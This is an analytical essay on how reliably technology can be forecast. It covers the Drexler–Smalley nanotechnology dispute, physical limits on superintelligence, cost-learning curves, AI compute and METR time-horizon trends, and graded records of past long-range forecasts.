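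Smalley answered that fingers could not control whole molecules either, and that a machine without fingers would need something like enzymes, the proteins that guide reactions in living cells. He argued that enzymes work in water, where chemistry cannot produce steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes, because controlling the molecules' positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley objected that the atoms in a reaction must move together along a complicated path, and that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product. Drexler proposed solving this by choosing other conditions or another target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work.

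Smalley had to rule out every possible design to show that molecular manufacturing was impossible, whereas Drexler needed only one design that worked. Smalley did not come close, since his original objection was to a machine Drexler had not proposed. He ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work. But every part of Drexler's design had to work, and he claimed reliable reactions only for "suitably chosen reactants". The right question was which reactants are suitable and whether there are enough of them to build a factory, and only experiments or much better calculations could answer it.

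*A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Research Council report requested by Congress, examined self-assembly, in which molecules form structures by themselves as they jostle about. It found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices, but unlikely to be enough for complex ones, because errors accumulate. For example, if each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, an object with a million parts will be perfect 37 percent of the time, but one with ten million parts will be perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts. Practical factories therefore need ways to prevent or correct errors.

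The committee endorsed neither side on Drexler's more ambitious proposals. It accepted that his arguments used established science, and compared them to Tsiolkovsky's. It also described a protein complex in photosynthesis that does not operate in a watery environment, which counts against Smalley's claim about water. Positional chemistry had some experimental support, since researchers had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose fine tip can manipulate single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. But such experiments were slow and very difficult, and the committee concluded that the attainable reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of molecular factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

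The committee also found this kind of argument incomplete, because showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. In Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring*, the nanotechnology advocate J. Storrs Hall says that standard physics predicts that certain arrangements of atoms will behave as workable machine parts. That may well be true, but building a factory also requires a sequence of steps that starts from existing tools. The early rocket engineers had less to work out, since they already knew how to make tanks and pumps, though not good enough ones.

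Chemists have since made progress with molecular machines, though mostly not of Drexler's kind. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, quotes a history that runs from Jean-Pierre Sauvage's linking of two ring-shaped molecules in 1983 to Bernard Feringa's continuously spinning molecular rotor in 1999. Sauvage, Feringa and Fraser Stoddart shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. Living cells are full of machines on this scale, as Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* points out, so their possibility was never really in doubt. The dispute was about general-purpose factories making hard materials, and nobody has built one.

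In 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, although a well-organised effort might achieve them. He proposed starting with soft devices that assemble themselves in liquid, then using each generation to make harder, more capable devices. No nanofactory was built in those ten years. At a 2023 workshop held by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, researchers were still choosing between basic designs, including a molecular 3D printer and assembly with scanning microscopes.

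The claim that molecular manufacturing is possible never came with a date, so this history does not refute it, and waiting longer cannot refute it either. Until experiments on the individual reactions support it, the claim is much weaker than Tsiolkovsky's, even though both begin with accepted physics.

### Limits on any intelligent system

For advanced AI, there is no design to analyse, but some limits would apply to any design. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to be a system roughly as capable as a typical person. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, and argue that even ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

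Some limits on AI come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, so two computers on opposite sides of the Earth cannot exchange a question and an answer in less than about 85 milliseconds, even if the signals go straight through the planet. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at a given temperature, applies to AI as to any computer. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of given size and energy can hold.

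Other limits apply to how a machine observes and changes the world. Measurements have finite precision, which restricts what even an ideal reasoner could predict or control. Building things takes time and energy. Experiments that a computer cannot simulate accurately, such as many in biology, have to run at the speed of the process they study. An AI might therefore propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon but still have to wait months to learn how they affect patients.

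Mathematics also sets limits. No program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, suggests that some solvable problems would take impractically long. But Genewein and colleagues note that these results often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well in practice. For example, a delivery firm can use a short route for its vans even if it isn't the shortest possible.

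They also describe an upper bound on intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score measures an agent's average performance over all tasks a computer could in principle pose, weighted toward simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, updates their probabilities as evidence arrives and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI exactly, though programs can approximate it. The authors compare this to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a design for a modern combustion engine.

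These bounds are mostly too loose to settle practical questions. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would let a machine using the same power erase up to about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, but nobody knows how much intelligence that could support. Genewein and colleagues say their limits do not easily show whether ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

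Their argument is stronger when they reason from what computers can already do. People can copy a program exactly and run it on faster machines. If someone built a human-level system, millions or billions of copies could therefore run at many times its original speed, and the authors find it hard to argue that this would not amount to ASI. This reasoning is close to exploratory engineering, since it combines a part nobody has yet made with well-understood properties of computers. The conclusion depends on someone building the first system, on there being enough computing power for the copies, and on the copies working together well. The authors say that researchers do not yet know how much a group of near-identical systems gains from cooperating.

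Much else in their account remains unpredictable. They call it nearly impossible to predict true paradigm shifts, such as entirely new ways of building AI, as Popper's argument would suggest. They also cannot say how far AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors, because there is no precedent on which to base an estimate. Progress might accelerate sharply or soon peter out. They list possible obstacles, including shortages of data and money, but cannot say which would slow progress and which would stop it for years.

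Physical law can bound what is possible while leaving open the route, the cost, the date and the use. The bound is only as reliable as the theory and the calculation behind it. Before fission was discovered, physicists had seemingly sound reasons to think that a nucleus could not split into large pieces. Landauer's limit rests on the second law of thermodynamics, which has survived a century and a half of attempts to get round it. Some limits from complexity theory have weaker support because they depend on conjectures such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Many computer scientists have relied on this hypothesis to argue that faster methods for other problems cannot exist. Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations of it that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced in 2026.

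## How far ahead do technological trends hold?

Physical law does not determine when a technology will arrive, so forecasters who want a date usually extrapolate trends. Researchers have tested how well this works on dozens of technologies.

### Improvement with time and with production

The best-known trend is Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, which is growth of about 41 percent a year. Economists now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.

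Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, instead of time. Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacture, proposed in 1936 that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If cost falls 20 percent per doubling, ten doublings reduce it to about 11 percent of its starting level, whether they take ten years or fifty.

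The difference between Moore's law and Wright's law matters to a government that wants cheap solar power. Under Moore's law, the price falls with time no matter what the government does, so the government might as well wait, but under Wright's law, buying panels now makes later panels cheaper.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws and several alternatives on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each technology, they fitted each law to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast most accurately, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined time and production fitted the past well but forecast badly, because its extra flexibility let it fit the noise.

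The two laws do almost equally well because production of most technologies grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 4.4 percent every year, and both laws give the same forecast. Past data therefore rarely show whether costs fall because of time or production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law on 51 technologies, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. They also note that lower costs may increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

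### How fast the errors grow

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the logarithm of a technology's price changes by a constant drift μ (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) plus a random shock n, whose standard deviation is K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

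The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the changes over m past years and projects it t years ahead. Two kinds of error then add up. The t future shocks contribute a variance of K²t. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and projecting it over t years multiplies that variance by t². The total is:

error variance ≈ K²(t + t²/m)

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.15 and the drift at −0.10, or a fall of about 10 percent a year. With ten years of data, the variance of a forecast ten years ahead is 0.15² × (10 + 10), or 0.45. The square root is 0.67, and because y is a logarithm, the typical error is a factor of e^0.67, or about 2. At twenty years the variance is 1.35 and the typical error is a factor of about 3.2. The central forecast for twenty years ahead is 14 percent of today's price, with a typical range from 4 to 43 percent. A forecaster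 can therefore be fairly confident that modules will be much cheaper, but not about how much cheaper.

The two parts of the variance are equal when the forecast horizon, t, equals the length of the record, m. When the horizon is longer than the record, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rate of progress.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of past costs, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because unusually fast or slow progress in one year tends to continue into the next. With that correction, the typical errors in the solar example become factors of about 2.6 at ten years and 5.2 at twenty. At the longest horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast.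 Expert judgement is not obviously better. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

These results are encouraging, but they apply to technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant fall in cost, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the 1950s could not have known that nuclear power would be one of the 13. A technology that nobody has built has no cost record. A trend can help predict when it will arrive only if the forecaster knows which measurable quantity it depends on and how much of that quantity it needs.

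### Computing power and scaling laws

For AI, the obvious quantity to extrapolate is computing power. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 times for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 times for spending on hardware and 3 times for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product down to 10 and call this growth in effective compute. Ten more years at this rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

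When a technology improves quickly, even a large error in estimating how much of it is needed may barely change the forecast date. Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical size of a uranium bomb by a factor of more than seventy. If a technology gets 10 percent cheaper each year, an error that large in the amount required moves the date at which it becomes affordable by about 40 years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same error moves the date by less than two years.

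Mistakes about the growth rate matter much more. If growth were fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the ten-year total would be about 10 million instead of 10 billion. Spending on hardware cannot grow 2.5 times a year for a decade, because a rise of about 9,500-fold would take it far above the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues allow for a slowdown in spending, but they estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would make a given AI system at least four times cheaper to run each year, or about a million times cheaper in ten years.

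More compute matters only if it makes AI systems more capable, and scaling laws describe part of that connection. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss is its average prediction error. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss falls as a power of the compute used in training. This relationship has the same form as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative production. If the exponent is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down.

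Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not which abilities will appear. The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and abilities such as multiplying large numbers or finding a flaw in a program help predict very few of the words in it. A model could acquire either ability with hardly any change in its loss. A developer may therefore predict a model's loss accurately before training it and still be surprised by what the model can do.

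### The length of task an AI can complete

To forecast abilities, people have to measure them directly. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains how it calculates this measure. First, professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt each task while being timed. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

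GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which means it was estimated to complete about half of the tasks that take people that long, however long the model itself takes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A January 2026 revision by METR (2026) put the time horizon's doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record, but only 130.8 days for models since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems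 remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

METR acknowledges the measure's weaknesses. The best models failed so few of the older tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. Models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human completion times are probably too long, because the people METR hired did not know the projects as well as an employee would.

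The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time need not mean steady improvement, and some periods of rapid growth may be due more to the scale than to better models.

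In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection, using figures OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were constant, the trend would still be useful, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 22 months at the recent rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that progress on real work is slower as well as delayed. The comparison over time covers only June to October 2026 at OpenAI, so it is too early to be sure that the gap is growing.

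### When the rate changes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that progress in AI capabilities sped up after 2024. Such a change can greatly alter a forecast. Over three years, time horizons grow about 48-fold at the longer of METR's two doubling times and about 330-fold at the shorter.

Nobody could tell at the time whether the faster rate would last. Todd (2026), who writes about the prospects for AI, recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 progress might just as easily have returned to its old rate. He often chose forecasts halfway between the two trends. Progress continued at the faster rate, and most of the forecasts that missed were too low.

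That compromise was reasonable. When Farmer and Lafond varied the number of past years behind each forecast, longer records gave smaller errors, up to the 16 years they could test properly. A forecaster who followed that finding would have used the whole record of AI progress and been even further off than Todd. But using only the latest year is dangerous too. By their formula, a two-year forecast has an error variance of 6K² with one year of data and 2.8K² with five. The formula assumes that the true rate never changes, so a forecaster needs some knowledge of why the rate changed to decide when to discard old data. In this case, developers were making much more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. But a forecaster who knew this still had to guess how long the gains would continue.

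The same problem has returned in 2026. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). For capabilities more broadly, METR's range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to AI research probably explains most of the acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

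OpenAI's figures show an even sharper change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine how well 13 of the company's models predict text from its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws relate the error to compute rather than to time, so they do not rule out such a jump, but extending the trend from the previous four years would have missed it. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, and nobody yet knows whether it will last.

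### When does a trend deserve to be called a law?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends trends much further than any of these researchers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how his argument developed. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing rapidly and eventually levelling off. But he argues that a new technology takes over and improves faster, as transistors did after vacuum tubes, so the successive S-curves together form an endless exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, traces it back to the Big Bang and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

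Kurzweil's chief critic on this point, the forecaster Theodore Modis, replies that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit, so the supposed exponential is only the first half of a larger S-curve. It is hard to tell from the data whether he is right. When a quantity has reached a tenth of its final ceiling, an S-curve lies only 10 percent below the exponential it started on, which is less than a typical year's shock in the price of solar modules. METR likewise says it did not fit an S-curve to time horizons because tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. Modis once estimated that internet use in the United States would level off at about 72 percent of the population, but it later passed 90 percent. Extending an exponential can go just as wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal production, expected progress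 to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Fisher and Severini conclude that views of history, more than technical knowledge, divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it. Those who expect transformation tend to believe that growth has followed one pattern over very long periods and will continue to follow it. Some sceptics, such as Modis, also fit curves to long stretches of history but expect them to flatten. Others refuse to forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited an estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

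This is a good account of arguments about the 2040s, because no experiment can show which centuries of history are the right guide. It is less convincing for arguments about the next few years, where evidence can favour one side. Acemoglu also argued that when nobody has good information about what counts as success, AI systems that learn from people will not outdo them. METR's finding that AI is weaker at judgement than at coding gives this claim some support, since the result could have contradicted it.

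Every technological trend depends on people continuing to work, so none holds regardless of what people decide, as a law of physics does. A trend might still be called a law in a weaker sense if it has repeatedly predicted data that nobody used to fit it, if its usual errors are known, and if someone can explain what sustains it and so what would end it. Moore's law for chips met most of these conditions for decades. Time horizons have kept growing exponentially, but the rate has changed and the measure is still being revised. Kurzweil can explain why new technologies build on old ones, but not why the next should arrive on schedule.

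Moore's law also shows how much effort a steady trend can require. Fisher and Severini cite a study of several industries which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, firms must double their research effort every 13 years to keep improving at the same pace. Chip makers did expand their effort, partly because of Moore's law itself, so the forecast was partly self-fulfilling. From the 1990s, the industry turned it into a plan by publishing roadmaps of what chips should be able to do in future years, so that the makers of machines and materials could prepare together. No company wanted to fall behind a schedule that its competitors expected to meet.

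Something similar may be happening with AI. Fisher and Severini argue that if companies and governments believe human-level AI is inevitable, each has a strong reason to try to build it first, and that their belief would be a large part of what made it inevitable. Growth in hardware spending is one of the three trends behind the forecasts of effective compute, and it depends on what investors expect AI to become. A forecaster who extends that trend is partly measuring investors' confidence in the same forecast, and spending could fall quickly if they lost it.

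## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Forecasters rely mostly on judgement when they have no trend to extend. Many technology forecasts from the middle and late twentieth century have now reached their target dates, and several groups have graded them. One futurist scored 3 percent and a set of military forecasts scored 76 percent. A good part of that gap comes from differences in the graders' rules.

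### A hundred innovations expected by 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale. An item counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay", the second-highest point, or better. About 45 percent of the items met that standard.

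The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing and communications already getting better and cheaper in 1967 and continuing to do so. If he is right, expert judgement was most accurate where it could extend an existing trend.

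Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, partly because they gave a separate group of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, a range that reaches 83 percent. If they had given each of the hundred innovations a 90 percent chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. However, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

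### Whether it happened and when it happened

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule on a wider range of sources. They checked 310 forecasts in a project sponsored by the US Department of Defense, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the stated date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 therefore succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39 percent succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of longer ones.

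Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only time horizon and method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were best for predicting when. Events happened earlier than forecast about as often as they happened later, so the study does not support the common belief that forecasters are always too optimistic.

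Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much higher score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them. A forecast counted as fully correct if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in use, even experimentally. Graders could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Statements about information technology, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technology, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65, much the same contrast that Albright found.

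Kott and Perconti compare their 0.76 with the 14 percent in the earlier study, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a guided mortar round for 2020, and a firm began selling one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but it would fail under the 30 percent rule because the round arrived eight years before the permitted period began.

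Other choices also raised the score. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts too vague to grade and turned hedged statements (for example, that a technology might be available if certain research succeeded) into flat ones. Their list includes one forecast that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship and another that no ground or air platform would have such guns. Both could not be right, but one very probably would be. Most importantly, they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of their sources had forecast. They acknowledge this, and consider a missed technology as serious as a false forecast.

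*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead, again using the 30 percent rule. Of the 128 forecasts about technology, 37 percent succeeded. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead did no worse than ten-year ones (36 percent against 34), but the rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts, with a margin of three years at ten years and nine years at thirty.

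Only 10 of the 61 forecasts from expert opinion in this study succeeded. But nearly all 61 came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so it is impossible to tell whether the method or that report was at fault. Some of the report's forecasts were also hard to interpret. In one, the experts predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942, and the graders suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

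### Science-fiction writers and futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so their fame would not depend on having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, judged each prediction right, wrong or unclear, and rated how far it had departed from what people expected at the time. The results for predictions at least thirty years ahead appear in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*:

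| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, leaving out unclear | Difficult predictions, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 and 11 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 and 10 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 and 16 |

Counting the unclear predictions as wrong would lower the three shares to 35, 40 and 28 percent. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Most of the predictions in the table had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well the writers judged timing.

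The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that all had poor records. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent, Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon at 10 percent. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

Kurzweil's score depends heavily on the grader. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited him with 86 percent accuracy, while Luu gave the same list of predictions 7 percent. Karnofsky mentions two other gradings, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions about 2009 were graded true or weakly true about as often as false, and those about 2019 were graded false almost three times as often as true. No difference in method could justify the gap between Luu's 7 percent and Diamandis's 86 percent, so at least one of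 those two graders must have read the predictions very uncharitably or very generously.

Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than the scores. The worst forecasters applied one big idea to everything and knew little about each subject. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide figure came from poorer countries catching up. By contrast, the forecasters Luu found fairly accurate, such as the programmer Steve Yegge (50 percent) and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their own industry in depth.

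That may well be right, but Luu picked the accurate forecasters from memory, and admits that this could bias the comparison. People tend to remember forecasters who turned out to be right. Luu also scores the economist Bryan Caplan as 100 percent accurate, mostly for conservative bets against other people's bad predictions. That record shows good judgement, but it doesn't show that Caplan could have foreseen the smartphone.

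### Early forecasts of AI

The best-known failed forecasts concern AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine was more likely than not to be built before the end of the century. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

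None of these events happened by the predicted date. The chess forecast was right about what a computer could do but wrong about when, since Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. Good gave a rough probability, slightly better than even, so one miss is not strong evidence of poor judgment. These forecasts come from a time when researchers had very little experience of what made AI programs improve, and they may not be typical even of that time. Simon's is famous because it was bold and wrong, and when Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most expected human-level AI to take well over twenty years.

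In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. According to their abstract, reproduced by Open Philanthropy, experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all predict AI in twenty years, at least two of them are wrong. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, adds that the predictions differ by about a century, so most of them must be inaccurate whenever AI arrives, although the whole spread of predictions might still be informative.

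Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. People have often repeated the finding as proof that expertise is useless here, but it should no longer count as evidence. The correction does not by itself show that the experts were more accurate.

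### Probabilities for the next 25 years

Hardly any of these forecasters gave probabilities. However, in a study begun in 1988 and extended in 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people how likely certain political changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers chose matters that change slowly and rarely, to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders.

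A forecaster can score well on such rare events without knowing anything about the subject. If 3 countries out of 100 acquire nuclear weapons, giving every country a zero chance earns an excellent Brier score of 0.03. A companion paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), therefore uses a measure called the area under the curve. This is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired the weapons than to a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

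On nuclear weapons, a government would have done better to use the specialists' forecasts whatever probability it chose as its threshold for acting, because those forecasts raised fewer false alarms for the same number of real cases caught. On borders, which group did better sometimes depended on the threshold.

This is the best evidence that expert knowledge can still help with forecasts 25 years ahead, but it is narrow. Few countries acquired nuclear weapons in those decades, and by 1988 the technology was more than forty years old. The specialists had to judge which governments wanted a known device and could make it, which is easier than forecasting a device that nobody has designed.

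Tetlock's better-known work on superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly used questions that closed within six months. Unpublished results that Open Philanthropy reproduces include forecasts made about a year before a question closed. At that range, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate as they were four months before closing. Their accuracy may therefore decline slowly as the horizon lengthens, though a pattern seen over one year may not hold over thirty.

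### Is the record good enough to rely on?

Luke Muehlhauser looked for a usable record of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that old forecasts can teach very little. His first complaint is vague wording. In one forecast from 1964, "reliable" weather forecasts were due to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but there was no standard for how accurate they had to be. In another from the same year, a central data store with "wide access" was due between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that forecast true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

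Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration even if their wording had been precise. The studies also usually lack a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the time, that would show how hard the forecasts were. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their work, so they had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser also warns against drawing major conclusions from the study that his own foundation funded.

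Karnofsky accepts that the record is hard to judge, but thinks it is good enough to rebut the claim that nobody can foresee anything about the distant future. He calls the three writers' combined record mediocre but not hopeless. Although they were guessing casually, Asimov was right nearly half the time on predictions that were far from obvious. In Karnofsky's view, past forecasters were often overconfident, but that doesn't mean they had nothing worthwhile to say. Much more work has gone into recent forecasts of transformative AI, and he argues that people should take them seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

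Karnofsky is right that specific claims about life fifty years ahead would rarely come true by luck, and that a one-in-two chance of something enormous deserves attention. But his argument depends on the predictions having been hard, and Arb's difficulty ratings are guesses, made decades later, about what people used to find obvious. Muehlhauser's objections also still apply to anyone who wants a numerical probability. A government cannot use Asimov's record to judge whether a stated 30 percent chance of transformative AI within fifteen years should be 10 percent or 60 percent.

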